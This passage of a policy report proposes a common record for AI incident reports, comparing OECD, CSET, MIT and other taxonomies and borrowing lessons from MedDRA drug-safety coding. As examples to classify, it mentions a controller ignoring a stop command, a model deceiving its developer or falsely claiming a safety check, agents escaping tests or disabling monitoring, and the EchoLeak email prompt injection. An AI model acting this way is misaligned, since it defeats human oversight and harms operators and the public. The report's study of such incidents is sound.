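| High-action autonomy (human-out-of-the-loop) | No human approves or supervises the actions |
| Other | The submitter explains |

### Fitting frontier-model reports into the fields

The severity list is the framework's main advantage for frontier reports because it includes events without harm. A California or New York report that a model deceived its developer would fit under "serious hazard", since both laws require evidence of materially increased catastrophic risk.

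But the harm type is mandatory even for a hazard, and Perset and Aranda use "harm" for both actual and potential harm. Someone coding a deception report has to name the harm that might have followed, so "physical" in that record does not mean anybody was hurt.

The severity field also accepts several answers, which makes the codes harder to interpret. Suppose a model's cyberattack on a hospital injures one patient and could have shut down the region's emergency services. The submitter might tick "incident", "serious hazard", "physical" and "critical infrastructure". These codes don't show that the injury happened and the shutdown did not. Every disaster is also a serious incident, and every serious incident is an incident, so one submitter may tick three levels where another ticks one. Counting ticks would then overstate the number of incidents. The common record should have one single-choice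 field for the severity of the harm that occurred and another for the harm that could plausibly have followed, each with its own harm type.

The code "physical" covers both death and injury. Only the optional field for quantifying harm distinguishes them, so a record with just the mandatory fields cannot show whether anybody died. The OECD's own incident monitor already splits the code into "physical (death)" and "physical (injury)", and the common record should do the same. The record also needs a field for whether the harm is reversible, because ground (b) of the EU definition covers only irreversible disruptions of infrastructure. Perset and Aranda list reversibility as a dimension of harm, but it is not one of the 29 criteria.

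The OECD framework makes date and country optional, perhaps because a member of the public may not know them. But a coder needs both to recognise that reports from two regimes describe the same accident. Perset and colleagues allow other reporting forms to make more criteria mandatory, so the common record can require both and accept "unknown" as an answer.

The OECD schema has only one date field, for the first known occurrence of an incident. Hoefer recounts that an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026. The company detected it in late September, and the police heard about it in early October. The schema would record only the July date, so the delay that the police criticised would be missing unless the description mentioned it.

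Most of the other metadata is easy to fill in. The title and description are free text, and the original report can serve as the supporting material if the law allows its release. The system's name and version are optional but worth requiring from developers. A single field lists the organisations that developed or deployed the system. In the chlorine case, it would list both the AI company and the water utility, so the coder should note which of them built the controller and which ran it.

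The fields for economic context also work well for the chlorine accident. The infrastructure codes include "Water supply and wastewater management", and the industry field uses an international standard classification. Breadth of deployment ranges from a pilot project to use across several sectors or countries. The codes for affected stakeholders, which are among the fields for people, include "workers". The field for AI principles would probably contain "safety", which adds little to a report of an injury.

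Six criteria are checkboxes, including the links to the training data and to the model. An empty box could mean "no", "unknown" or "not asked", so the common record should replace each checkbox with a list of explicit answers.

The task list includes chatbots, forecasting, recommendation, planning and content generation, but has no category for an agent that operates a computer or runs its own code, so many frontier incidents will end up under "other" or in a category that barely fits. The field for usage rights is more useful because it can separate models released under open-source licences from restricted ones.

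The framework has a checkbox for interactions between several AI systems, with room for a short explanation. This suits incidents involving teams of agents, but the checkbox does not show which system did what. Sidhu and colleagues treat how to record each system's contribution as an open question, and GovAI recommends more reliable ways to trace actions to particular agents.

The field for actions taken has codes for prevention, mitigation, ceasing and remediation, each with room for text. It fits well with what signatories of the European Code must report about their response. The field for steps to reproduce the incident needs more care. These steps help engineers find a fault, but if a model helped somebody with a biological weapon, they could also help others do the same. Coders should keep such steps out of any widely shared record.

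### Facts that have no field

The internal-use item in California and New York reports has no counterpart among the 29 OECD criteria. The closest codes are "research and development" under business function and "pilot project" under breadth of deployment. Both would also fit a drug company testing a model it had bought, so neither identifies internal use by the developer.

The framework also has no field for whether a model was in training, under test or in ordinary use. The omission is odd because the OECD definitions explicitly cover harm from development as well as use. The gap will matter more if legislators follow GovAI's recommendation to make incidents during training, evaluation and internal use reportable.

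Loss of control has no code of its own either. A controller that ignores a stop command and a car that misreads a road sign would probably both count as a "direct cause". In October 2026 the US standards institute NIST and two federal security agencies defined a "control incident" in voluntary guidance. As Hoefer describes it, a control incident occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits or oversight its operator has put in place, even if nobody outside the developer is affected. The guidance has a separate category for control near misses, and it excludes events that an attacker mainly directed, for example by planting instructions in text that the agent reads. In the OECD list, such an attack would fall under "overreliance and intentional misuse", the same code as a doctor's acceptance of a wrong diagnosis.

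The autonomy field doesn't solve the problem. The chlorine controller was built for human-on-the-loop operation, meaning its operators could order it to stop, but once it ignored them, it was operating as a human-out-of-the-loop system. Entering the intended level leaves the failure out of the record, while entering the actual level makes it look as if the company sold an unsupervised controller. Recording both levels would show the loss of control.

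A model's deception of its developer is even harder to categorize. "Failure to act" might describe the monitoring software that missed the deception, but not the deception itself. Other AI taxonomies may offer better codes for such causes.

The OECD framework does not record the legal basis of a report. The code "Failure to comply with legal frameworks" applies when a system breaks a law, such as one on data protection, not when a law requires a report. The submitter field can show that a report came from the organisation that developed the system, but not whether a law required the report or on which ground. An OECD record on its own therefore fails the second half of the test of preserved meaning, because a reader cannot tell why the event was reportable.

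### Who uses the framework in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no government appears to have adopted the framework as its official reporting form. The EU has come closest. In its draft guidance on Article 73, the European Commission (2025) seeks to align its incident monitoring with the OECD framework "wherever possible". This alignment applies only to high-risk systems because, as A&O Shearman points out, the guidance does not cover reports about general-purpose models under Article 55.

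So far, the EU and OECD definitions are more alike than their forms. Sidhu and colleagues found that the Commission's approach identifies the product by its database number, serial number and software version, while the OECD puts more weight on how people use a system and how autonomous it is. The Commission begins with open questions about the cause and leaves the root cause to a final report, whereas the OECD offers categories of cause from the start. A provider that completes the EU template has not produced an OECD record, so a coder still needs a crosswalk between the two.

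The OECD intended to test the framework by letting people submit incidents to its monitor in the new format. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes this feature as under development. In late September 2026, the monitor did not appear to accept submissions, and the OECD still labelled it a beta version that automatically monitors media discourse.

For now, the monitor's entries come from news stories. Language models sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated events, then fill in some of the framework's criteria from the top three articles about each event. The OECD warns that articles published more than four days after an event are likely to be recorded as a separate incident. This is a real risk for frontier incidents, because their details often emerge over months.

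The monitor does not follow the framework's code lists exactly. It has its own list of industries, combines the 14 AI principles into 10 and adds women to the affected stakeholders, so even these two OECD products need a small crosswalk between them.

Frontier incidents do reach the monitor through the press. The OECD's *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, a blog post of 4 December 2026, links to a monitor entry when it mentions the escape of agents from test environments at Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Google. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) uses the monitor's data to track shifts in coverage between 14 themes. But press reports probably cover only a small part of what happens, as the OECD's *AI Incidents* acknowledges. This work has tested the criteria for coding news stories, so it provides little evidence of how well they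 work when a developer completes a form under a legal duty.

The framework may have more influence through technical standards. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, credits it with starting work on incident standards at the European standards body ETSI and the international body ISO. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, says companies have been slow to pool their data because a written record of harms can become evidence against them in product liability cases. Governments have also been slow, McGregor argues, because it is politically easier for them to collect data about security flaws than about harms that could expose powerful companies to lawsuits. McGregor therefore advises starting with AI security incidents. If McGregor is right, a form organised around harm will face resistance even if its fields are well designed.

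### Aligning early, and asking enough of developers

Perset and colleagues urge countries to align their reporting before they set up their own schemes, because doing so later would be "costly and inefficient". They don't estimate the cost, but the reasoning is plausible, since changing a form already in use requires new software, new guidance and recoding old reports. The best time to align California's statute and the European Code has passed. It may not have passed for the final Article 73 template or any extra questions that New York's oversight office decides to ask, so OECD fields would be easiest to add there.

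The main objection to using the framework for frontier reports is that it requires too little of developers. A form that anyone can complete for any AI system can't depend on records that only the developer has. A developer could satisfy all seven mandatory criteria with a title, a paragraph, its contact details, a few ticked boxes and a link to its own press release. The US federal guidance is much more demanding and, according to Hoefer, calls for tamper-resistant logs, a reconstruction of what the agents did and an analysis of root causes. GovAI wants reporting rules to specify which data developers must preserve. Perset and colleagues partly accept the objection, saying that additional guidelines may help with information from "specific actors with privileged access".

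But making the whole form more demanding would shut out people who have no such access. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that open models and AI agents urgently need independent incident reporting. It cites a June 2026 University of Toronto demonstration that publicly available models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. The victim of such a worm might know only what happened to their own machines, and there might be no developer with logs to add.

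The common record can serve both groups if it uses the OECD criteria for every report and adds separate fields for developers. These should cover the regime and legal ground, the stage of development, internal use, loss of control, deception and the technical evidence the developer holds. In a report from the victim of a computer worm, the developer fields would contain "not asked", but analysts could still group the report with those from companies by severity and type of harm.

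## Other AI incident taxonomies that can fill the gaps

The developer fields in the common record still need code lists. Researchers have published several sets of categories for AI incidents, most of which cover either the harm or its cause. Other researchers have drafted templates and criteria for mandatory reporting.

### Taxonomies of harm

CSET published its AI Harm Framework in July 2023, after its staff spent a year coding about 100 incidents from the AI Incident Database. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) separates tangible harm, which an outsider can observe and verify, such as a broken arm, from intangible harm, which usually cannot be observed directly, such as psychological distress. CSET's coders disagreed more often about intangible harm. In one incident, an automated camera at a Scottish football match kept following a referee's bald head instead of the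 ball, and it is debatable whether that harmed anyone.

The California and New York grounds mainly cover tangible harms, while the EU's ground (c), infringement of fundamental rights, often involves intangible harm. Counts of tangible harm should therefore be easier to compare when pooling reports from different laws. The common record doesn't need an extra field to separate tangible from intangible harm, because analysts can sort most of the OECD harm types that way later.

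CSET also separates harm that occurred from harm that could reasonably have occurred, a category that includes near misses. But its examples of near misses conflict. In the 2023 framework, a self-driving car that runs a red light at an empty crossing is not a near miss, because nobody was in immediate danger. In *AI Incidents*, Dixon and Frase's 2025 CSET brief on mandatory reporting, a car that fails to stop at a stop sign when no other cars are present is a near miss. Both would be hazards under the OECD definition. Anyone who wants to count near misses separately must first decide whether a near miss requires someone to have been in immediate danger.

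MIT's domain taxonomy has seven domains, such as misinformation and malicious use, and 24 subdomains. The AI Incident Database's *MIT* page lists 23 subdomains, so coders should note which version they use. Although Sidhu and colleagues class the taxonomy as one of harm, Mylius (2025) points out in *Scalable AI Incident Classification* that it sorts risks and has no categories for physical harm, financial loss or property damage. Mylius therefore added a severity scale with ten types of harm based on CSET's taxonomy. The version of this scale in the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* has 13 types.

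Despite this gap, the domain taxonomy is useful for frontier reports because some of its subdomains are similar to the grounds for reporting in California and New York.

| State ground | Closest MIT subdomains |
|---|---|
| Theft of or tampering with model weights | AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, and mass harm; AI possessing dangerous capabilities |
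| Loss of control | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values; lack of capability or robustness |
| Deception of the developer | AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values |

Loss of control is the hardest to place because the company is unlikely to know the cause on the first day. The chlorine controller incident belongs in the subdomain for conflicting goals if the controller kept dosing in pursuit of a goal of its own, or under lack of robustness if it malfunctioned.

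These categories have also had little use. On the AI Incident Database's page, 253 of the 261 incidents in the system failures domain come under lack of capability or robustness, which leaves eight for all the other subdomains, including the one for conflicting goals.

### Taxonomies of cause

The Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy (GMF) covers a system's purpose, the techniques it used and the technical fault that led to the harm. News stories seldom identify the fault, so coders mark each label as "known" (almost certain) or "potential" (probable). According to the AI Incident Database's *GMF* page, coders also attach the passage that supports the label and can explain their choice in comments.

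The common record should adopt these confidence labels and supporting passages, which let a reader check a code against the source text. It would also need a third label, "ruled out", because a company may suspect a cause at first and reject it in its final report. GMF's fault categories are less suitable because "underfitting" and "distributional bias" describe a faulty classifier better than an agent that ignores a stop command.

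MIT's causal taxonomy is much simpler. It has one field for the entity that caused the event (human or AI), one for intent and one for timing (before or after deployment), and each also has an "other" option. Coders can fill in all three fields quickly, but timing and intent are awkward for frontier reports.

MIT interprets deployment as use by end users, not just by developers. An agent that escapes from a test and one that deletes files while helping the developer's own engineers would therefore both be "pre-deployment". Answering the states' question about internal use requires separating these cases. Of the 988 incidents with MIT codes on the AI Incident Database's page, only 22 are pre-deployment. The number is low partly because the database depends on public sources, and Hoffmann and Frase note that developers rarely publish details of their development process. Pre-deployment incidents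 could make up a much larger share of legal reports.

Coders mark an event's intent as "intentional" if the event was an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. If a model turns off its monitoring to finish a task, one coder may choose "intentional" because the model was pursuing a goal, while another may choose "unintentional" because nobody at the company wanted this to happen.

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, offer a framework specifically for agents, based on methods for investigating human error in fields such as aviation. It has three groups of causes:

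- *System factors* come from how the developer built the agent. They include training data, learning methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or malicious text on a web page.
- *Cognitive errors* are failures in observation, understanding, decision-making or action. Ezell and colleagues stress that the term does not imply a human-like mind.

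The four kinds of cognitive error give four possible explanations for the chlorine controller's failure to stop.

| Function that failed | Possible explanation |
|---|---|
| Observation | The controller did not register the stop command |
| Understanding | It treated the command as applying to another pump |
| Decision-making | It gave its dosing target priority over the command |
| Action | It tried to close the valve but sent an invalid instruction |

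An engineer would fix each of these differently, but the OECD code "direct cause" could cover all four.

Choosing between them takes evidence that may be available only to the developer or operator. Ezell and colleagues illustrate this with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let hidden instructions in an email extract confidential data. Public information did not show whether Copilot failed to recognise the instructions as malicious or recognised them and complied anyway. To find out, investigators would need activity logs, the model's written reasoning and documentation of its defences, though the written reasoning may not match how the model reached its decision.

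The evidence may also be deleted. Ezell and colleagues report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and longer when it detected a breach of its usage policies. If a company with a similar policy discovers an incident two months after it happened, it may no longer be able to establish the cause.

### Templates and criteria for mandatory reporting

In their 2025 brief, Dixon and Frase examine 12 AI databases and documents, along with reporting systems from transport, healthcare and cybersecurity. They adopt the OECD's types of harm but want more detail on severity, including how long the harm lasted, how many people it affected and whether it can be remedied.

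Dixon and Frase's most useful addition for frontier reports is a description of the safeguards already in place. If a model deceives its developer, the authority needs to know which controls the model got around, and the OECD framework has no field for this. Signatories of the European Code must already describe safeguards that failed, so their reports could fill such a field immediately. Dixon and Frase would also require technical documents such as a model card, which summarizes a model's design, intended use and test results, but a model still in training may not have one.

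The template that Sidhu and colleagues published in July 2026 is closer to a finished form. Reporters mark each report as initial, follow-up or final, and the authority assigns an incident number that links reports on the same incident. This would prevent updates from being counted as new incidents, which could happen under the European Code. The template also defines an incident's end date as the day the system returned to normal, which is 5 March in the chlorine example. The Commission's draft template doesn't make clear whether the end date is when the system was repaired or when the harm ended.

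The template has one box for what the system did, where reporters should avoid causal explanations, and another for suspected causes. Reporters can also fill in the system section separately for each system involved and mark which contributed most. For incidents with teams of agents, this makes the template better than the OECD's single checkbox.

But its list of harms omits critical infrastructure, its list of intended uses has no entry for coding or computer-using agents, and it has no questions about internal use or development stage. Those questions may be missing because Sidhu and colleagues wrote their monitoring guidelines for deployed systems.

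*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) addresses the different problem of deciding when an incident needs an international response. It tests eight criteria on ten incidents. Five qualified for escalation, two qualified for a lower-level alert, and three warranted no international response.

One criterion from Gomez and colleagues groups incidents that share a root cause. For example, xAI's Grok chatbot generated about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. They consider that each image might be a minor or moderate harm, but that the whole series was severe. For cases like this, the common record should have a cluster number that links separate events with the same suspected cause, in addition to the event number that links several reports of one event.

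Some harms can't be divided into separate events. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They propose that companies track such rates continuously and report abnormal increases. These figures belong in a separate statistical series, because an incident record requires an event with an identifiable date.

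Gomez and colleagues' paper should be used carefully as a source for a crosswalk, because for the ground on stolen weights it quotes the wider definition from SB 53's whistleblower provisions instead of the one for incident reports.

### One taxonomy or several

Sidhu and colleagues hold that taxonomies, unlike legal definitions, can coexist. Using them together works only if coders apply each taxonomy to every report. If one team codes the causes of 100 incidents and another codes the harms of a different 100, nobody can tell which causes led to which harms.

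The AI Incident Database hosts the CSET, GMF and MIT taxonomies. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model had assigned MIT codes to all 1,200 incidents in the database by October 2025. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us* page now gives a total of 1,600. Sidhu and colleagues say that nobody has applied any of the three taxonomies to the whole database. They may have missed the MIT results because these are on MIT's own site and the database's page shows codes for only 988 incidents.

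Automatic coding makes it far less work to use several taxonomies, although its accuracy needs separate checks. A language model can add a harm code to an old report if the text describes the injuries, but it cannot supply facts the report leaves out, such as what was in an agent's logs. Analysts can therefore add a harm taxonomy later, but questions about causes have to be on the reporting form while the evidence still exists.

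A taxonomy can also include its own definition of an AI incident, so taxonomies and definitions are less separate than Sidhu and colleagues suggest. CSET counts a harm only if it would not have happened without the AI system's behaviour. Hoffmann and Frase therefore exclude the 2017 crash of a driverless metro train in Delhi, which happened because staff had not applied the brakes after maintenance. The OECD list has a code for human error, so a coder using it might include the crash. When a report meets a law's threshold but not a taxonomy's definition, the coder should enter "outside this taxonomy" and keep the report in the total.

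*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) argues for a single standard. It compares the AI Incident Database with the AIAAIC Repository, another public collection, and finds that their basic fields are incompatible and that neither has a field for cause or severity. It proposes a shared schema of 30 fields, along with a specialised taxonomy for sectors such as telecommunications and energy, because a general one might miss important details. The proposal is compatible with Sidhu and colleagues' position, since one schema can hold several code lists.

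### Which fields to add

Each new field takes reporters' time and will be empty in older records. Three still seem worth adding, besides the administrative fields for the law and legal ground.

| Field | Proposed codes | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Development stage | Training; evaluation; internal use; limited release; general release | MIT's timing field, with finer codes |
| System behaviour | Loss of control; deception of the developer; dangerous assistance; other wrong output or action; no system failure | The state grounds and the template by Sidhu and colleagues |
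| Contributing factors | System; context; cognitive error | Ezell and colleagues |

All three should accept "unknown" and "not asked". The fields for behaviour and contributing factors should allow several answers, each with a confidence label and a supporting passage.

**Development stage** is the easiest to justify because California and New York already require part of the answer, and the developer normally knows it immediately. Outside frontier AI, *Who is Responsible When AI Fails* (2025) already classifies 202 privacy and ethical incidents by stage of the AI lifecycle.

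The stages can overlap, however. A company may evaluate a model by giving it work that its engineers need done. The company may prefer to label this "evaluation" rather than "internal use", because Europe's research exemption might cover an in-house test. One way to limit this problem is to choose "internal use" whenever staff relied on the model's output for their work.

The **system behaviour** field would have separate codes for loss of control and deception. A company can often describe what its system did before it knows why, so even a report filed within New York's 72-hour deadline could have a useful entry in this field. The code "no system failure" would cover cases such as an outsider stealing the model's weights.

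The main difficulty is that "deception" is already an interpretation. A model that wrongly states that it has run a safety check may have deceived its developer or made a mistake. Marking the code as "potential" shows this uncertainty but does not settle which of the two happened.

**Contributing factors** would be the most useful field for preventing further incidents, because the same weakness may recur at several companies. It will also be left blank most often, especially in Californian reports that the developer never updates. Analysts should not compare causes between regimes without checking how many reports in each regime list any. The field should be optional, and the three broad codes are probably enough for a shared record. Authorities could keep finer details, such as a fault in the system prompt, in their own files to protect trade secrets.

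A separate field for intent is harder to defend. It would help distinguish attacks from malfunctions, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies about half of reported incidents as intentional. Gomez and colleagues left intent out of their criteria because investigators can rarely determine it early and do not need it to decide whether to escalate. That argument is weaker for a record that coders can correct later. It is also unclear whose intent the field describes, which is a more serious problem.

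A simpler solution is to divide the OECD code "overreliance and intentional misuse" into separate codes for overreliance, misuse by a user, and attack by an outsider. Coders would then record human intent where it affects the response, without having to decide what a model intended.

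## How drug safety codes reports from many countries: MedDRA

Since 1999, drug regulators have coded reports from many countries with one list of terms, the Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities (MedDRA). They therefore have long experience with the problems that a common record for AI incidents will face. Regulators and drug companies use MedDRA to code *adverse events*, meaning anything harmful or unwanted that happens to someone taking a medicine, whether or not the medicine caused it.

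### Why regulators wanted one dictionary

In the early 1990s, the code for a patient's rash depended on where the patient lived and whether the drug was already on sale. According to the ICH's *Introductory Guide MedDRA Version 27.1* (2024), most European organisations combined WHO-ART, the World Health Organization's list of adverse reactions, with the ninth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-9). American organisations usually combined a US version of ICD-9 with COSTART, a list from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Japan had its own versions of the international lists. Companies often used ICD terms in clinical trials and one of the reaction lists after a drug went on sale. This made it hard to check whether a problem seen in trials also occurred in patients who took the drug later. Converting data from one list to another took time and could lose or distort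 some of it.

The ICH, a council of drug regulators and industry bodies that harmonises technical rules for medicines, took up the problem in October 1994. It started one project on terminology and another on electronic standards for sending data. The terminology group built on a working dictionary that had grown out of the British regulator's own. Even so, it didn't have a usable version until July 1997, and the first release came in March 1999, more than four years after the work began.

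The ICH owns MedDRA, and a contractor, the Maintenance and Support Services Organization (MSSO), maintains it under an ICH committee. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025), written by three MSSO staff, says that MedDRA became an international standard after the European, Japanese and US regulators adopted it. Regulators use it for free, while companies pay a subscription that rises with their turnover.

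### Five levels, from a patient's phrase to an organ class

MedDRA has five levels. Suppose a patient reports feeling queasy after taking a new tablet. The table shows the term for "feeling queasy" at each level, from lowest to highest, as in Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, along with the number of terms at that level in September 2025.

| Level | Terms | Example |
|---|---|---|
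| System organ class | 27 | Gastrointestinal disorders |
| High level group term | 337 | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms |
| High level term | 1,739 | Nausea and vomiting symptoms |
| Preferred term | 27,163 | Nausea |
| Lowest level term | 90,471 | Feeling queasy |

The totals for the top three levels should still be correct. The newsletter RegIntelHub reported that the March 2026 release added one high level term and merged another. September releases change only the two lowest levels.

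The coder chooses only the lowest level term. Each lowest level term belongs to exactly one preferred term, and the dictionary already links that preferred term to the levels above it, so software can fill in the higher levels. Two coders who both choose "Feeling queasy" therefore cannot disagree about whether to classify it as a stomach problem.

A preferred term stands for a single medical concept, and analysts usually count reports at this level. The lowest level terms under it may be synonyms, different spellings or narrower versions of the concept. For example, "Bruising of face" and "Bruising of leg" both belong to "Contusion". Because the lowest level terms include so many everyday phrases, a coder can usually choose one close to the reporter's wording, and that term is already linked to a preferred term.

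MedDRA leaves out most descriptions of severity, as well as the patient's age and sex and how common an event is. These facts go into other fields of the report. If severity were part of the terms, the dictionary would need a mild, moderate and severe version of almost every symptom.

The ICH does not consider MedDRA a formal taxonomy, because the same level of the hierarchy can be much more detailed in one organ class than in another. If a drug is linked to ten preferred terms for the eye and two for the kidney, an analyst therefore cannot conclude from those counts that it harms the eyes more than the kidneys.

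### Terms that belong to several groups

Some of the 27 organ classes group events by cause (infections), some by the part of the body affected (eye disorders) and some by purpose (surgical procedures). These classes inevitably overlap, so MedDRA lets a preferred term belong to several of them. An aural polyp, a growth in the ear, is in both the class for ear disorders and the class for tumours, cysts and polyps.

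This would inflate the totals in any table that covers all the classes, because the polyp would appear twice. Each preferred term therefore has one *primary* class and appears only under that class in such a table. An analyst looking for every kind of growth can still find the polyp by searching the tumour class.

A term's primary class is normally the part of the body where the disease appears. Infections, tumours and congenital conditions are exceptions, which MedDRA groups by type so that a sudden rise in infections, for example, is easy to see in routine tables. If a term fits more than one exception, a fixed order determines its primary class, so a congenital tumour has congenital conditions as its primary class.

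A primary class keeps a term from being counted twice, but a patient can still be counted more than once. A report of nausea and a rash adds one event to each of two classes, so adding up all the classes gives the number of events, not patients or reports. Tables made from the common record's multiple-choice fields will have the same limitation, so each should show the number of separate incidents beside the number of codes.

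Some medical questions involve terms from several organ classes. Anaphylactic shock, a severe allergic reaction, can affect the kidneys, liver, heart and lungs. *Ontological and Non-Ontological Resources for Associating Medical Dictionary for Regulatory Activities Terms* points out that a high level term cannot include all the signs of anaphylactic shock, because it groups only terms from the same organ class.

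Standardised MedDRA Queries (SMQs) fill this gap with ready-made lists of terms, each for one medical condition. A list typically has 50 to 200 terms, according to *Patterns of use and impact of standardised MedDRA query analyses*. Many SMQs have a narrow version, with terms that very probably indicate the condition, and a broad version, which adds terms that might. The broad search misses fewer real cases than the narrow one but returns more irrelevant ones. A few SMQs also have an algorithm that requires certain combinations of terms.

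An SMQ finds reports that somebody should read, but a match does not establish that the patient had the condition. The query does not change the codes in the reports, so an analyst can apply one written this year to reports from ten years ago without recoding them.

### Separate places for fields, codes and the reporter's words

The ICH's second project, on electronic transfer, led to a family of standards that includes E2B, the format for sending a report on a single case. E2B determines which fields a report has, and MedDRA supplies the codes for some of them. In this account's terms, E2B is the schema and MedDRA is the taxonomy. The current version, E2B(R3), has these fields for each reaction, among others:

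- the reaction in the reporter's own words and language, with a translation if needed
- the MedDRA code, and the MedDRA version it comes from
- the start and end dates, and the outcome
- a separate answer for each criterion that could make the reaction serious

A narrative of the whole case goes in a separate field. A reader who doubts the code "Nausea" can check the patient's words in the same record. The MSSO can add hundreds of terms without anyone redesigning the form.

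Regulators differ in where the coding happens. According to the Danish Medicines Agency's *Guidance on MedDRA version upgrade* (2007), companies and authorities use MedDRA in the electronic reports they exchange and send to EudraVigilance, the European safety database. The TGA, Australia's medicines regulator, assigns MedDRA terms before a report enters its public database.

Shared codes let researchers work across databases. *Safety profile of chimeric antigen receptor T-cell immunotherapies (CAR-T) in clinical practice* examined European and US reports on two cancer treatments made from patients' own immune cells. According to the paper, the comparison was easy because both databases use MedDRA. The totals from the two databases still can't be added together, because one case may be reported to both regulators.

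Under E2B, the first organisation to send a case electronically gives it a worldwide case number, and every later sender has to keep that number. The number links the copies that pass between companies and authorities, but it cannot link separate reports of the same reaction from a doctor and a patient.

AI developers could do the same without waiting for regulators to cooperate. In the template by Sidhu and colleagues, the authority assigns the incident number, so the number links only the reports that authority receives. If the company in the chlorine example created its own number and included it in its reports to both Brussels and California, a coder could match them immediately. The number could go in the short statement that California already requires.

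### Coding only what the reporter said

Coders who share a dictionary can still interpret the same words differently, so an ICH working group publishes a guide to choosing terms, *MedDRA Term Selection: Points to Consider*, and updates it with each MedDRA release. One of its central rules is that coders must not add information. If a doctor reports abdominal pain with raised levels of the enzymes amylase and lipase, a medically trained coder will suspect pancreatitis. But the coder should enter the pain and the two test results, because the doctor did not diagnose pancreatitis.

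Coders must not leave information out either. They code every reported adverse event, even if they doubt the drug caused it. When the reporter gives a firm diagnosis with its usual symptoms, coding the diagnosis alone is enough. When the diagnosis is provisional, the guide's preferred option is to code both the diagnosis and the symptoms, because the symptom codes will still be correct if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

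The rule against inferring diagnoses reduces bias in the data. Suppose newspapers report that a drug may cause pancreatitis. Coders who infer diagnoses will start seeing pancreatitis in vague reports about that drug, but not in equally vague reports about others, and the database will then seem to confirm the news. The rule doesn't remove this bias completely, because the news can also influence what doctors report, but it keeps coders from adding to it.

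E2B has a separate field for expert judgement, where the sender, usually a company or a regulator, can enter its own diagnosis or reclassify the reaction. The company's physician can write "pancreatitis" there without changing what the doctor reported.

The common record should also separate the reporter's conclusions from the coder's, particularly about deception. Suppose a developer reports that its model claimed to have run a safety check that does not appear in the logs. The coder should enter "other wrong output or action" and put any suspicion of deception in a field for the coder's own assessment. If the developer files under California's fourth ground, however, it has itself alleged deception, and the coder should enter the deception code. The confidence labels borrowed from the GMF taxonomy show how sure someone is of a cause, but not whether that person is the reporter or the coder,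 so the record should identify whose conclusion it is.

### Changing the dictionary twice a year

Users can ask the MSSO to add or change a term, and its medical officers review each request. New releases come out in English on 1 March and 1 September, with translations two weeks later. For version 29.0, in March 2026, the MSSO approved 1,042 of 1,380 requests, according to RegIntelHub. The ICH's *What's New MedDRA Version 25.1* (2022) reports 871 approvals out of 1,083. The reviewers thus approve most requests and turn down roughly one in four or five.

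When a lowest level term becomes outdated or proves ambiguous, the MSSO marks it "non-current" and keeps it in the dictionary. Coders should no longer choose it, but old reports that contain it remain readable. Each term has an eight-digit code number that doesn't depend on its place in the hierarchy, so the MSSO can move a term to another group without giving it a new number.

Moving a term can still change the results of an analysis. Version 29.0 included 255 changes to preferred terms that affected existing SMQs, so the same query may return a different set of cases after the upgrade, even if no new reports have arrived. Analysts therefore need to state which version they used. Organisations that exchange reports must also switch versions at the same time, so the Danish Medicines Agency tells them to coordinate the date.

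The six months between MedDRA releases can be too long to wait for new terms. Version 23.0 came out on 1 March 2020 without any terms for COVID-19, so the MSSO issued 68 in a special release on 19 April. O'Hare and colleagues acknowledge that some national authorities and users were slow to adopt them because countries differed in their approval processes and readiness. A new kind of AI failure could require an equally quick addition, and authorities that must separately approve every change to a code list would probably be slow to adopt it too.

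### Converting the older dictionaries

The first release of MedDRA included a partial crosswalk, which put the codes of COSTART, WHO-ART and several other lists next to similar or identical MedDRA terms. A company could look up COSTART's "NAUSEA" and find MedDRA's "Nausea". Many of the old terms also became lowest level terms in MedDRA, which made historical data easier to transfer.

The ICH did not preserve the old hierarchies, so a term could end up under a different preferred term from before. MedDRA places the inherited term "Nausea vomiting and diarrhoea" under the preferred term "Vomiting", so anyone who counts diarrhoea by preferred term will miss the old reports with that code. The term is now non-current, and coders should enter the three symptoms separately, but this does not correct the earlier records. Correcting them would require a search for the old term at the lowest level.

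The ICH group that created MedDRA meant the old codes to help with the transition, and nobody updated them afterwards. By version 15.0, in 2012, most organisations had converted their data, and the MSSO removed the codes. A crosswalk that has to stay in use needs regular updates. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT MedDRA Simple Map package Release Notes* (2025) describe a map, updated yearly, between MedDRA and SNOMED CT, a terminology for patients' health records. The 2025 edition names the exact version of each terminology it connects. A crosswalk for AI reports should likewise give the date of each statute and form it connects.

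Converting free text is harder than converting codes. *CTG-DB* (2026) matched the adverse events in ClinicalTrials.gov, a public registry of clinical trials, with MedDRA terms. Of roughly 138,000 different phrases, 18.4% matched a term exactly and another 40.8% matched approximately. The remaining two-fifths got no code. Common phrases probably match more often than rare ones, so the share of patients covered may be higher. Simple text matching will not code AI incident reports, which have nothing similar to MedDRA's dictionary of 90,000 entries.

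### How the grouping changes which problems appear

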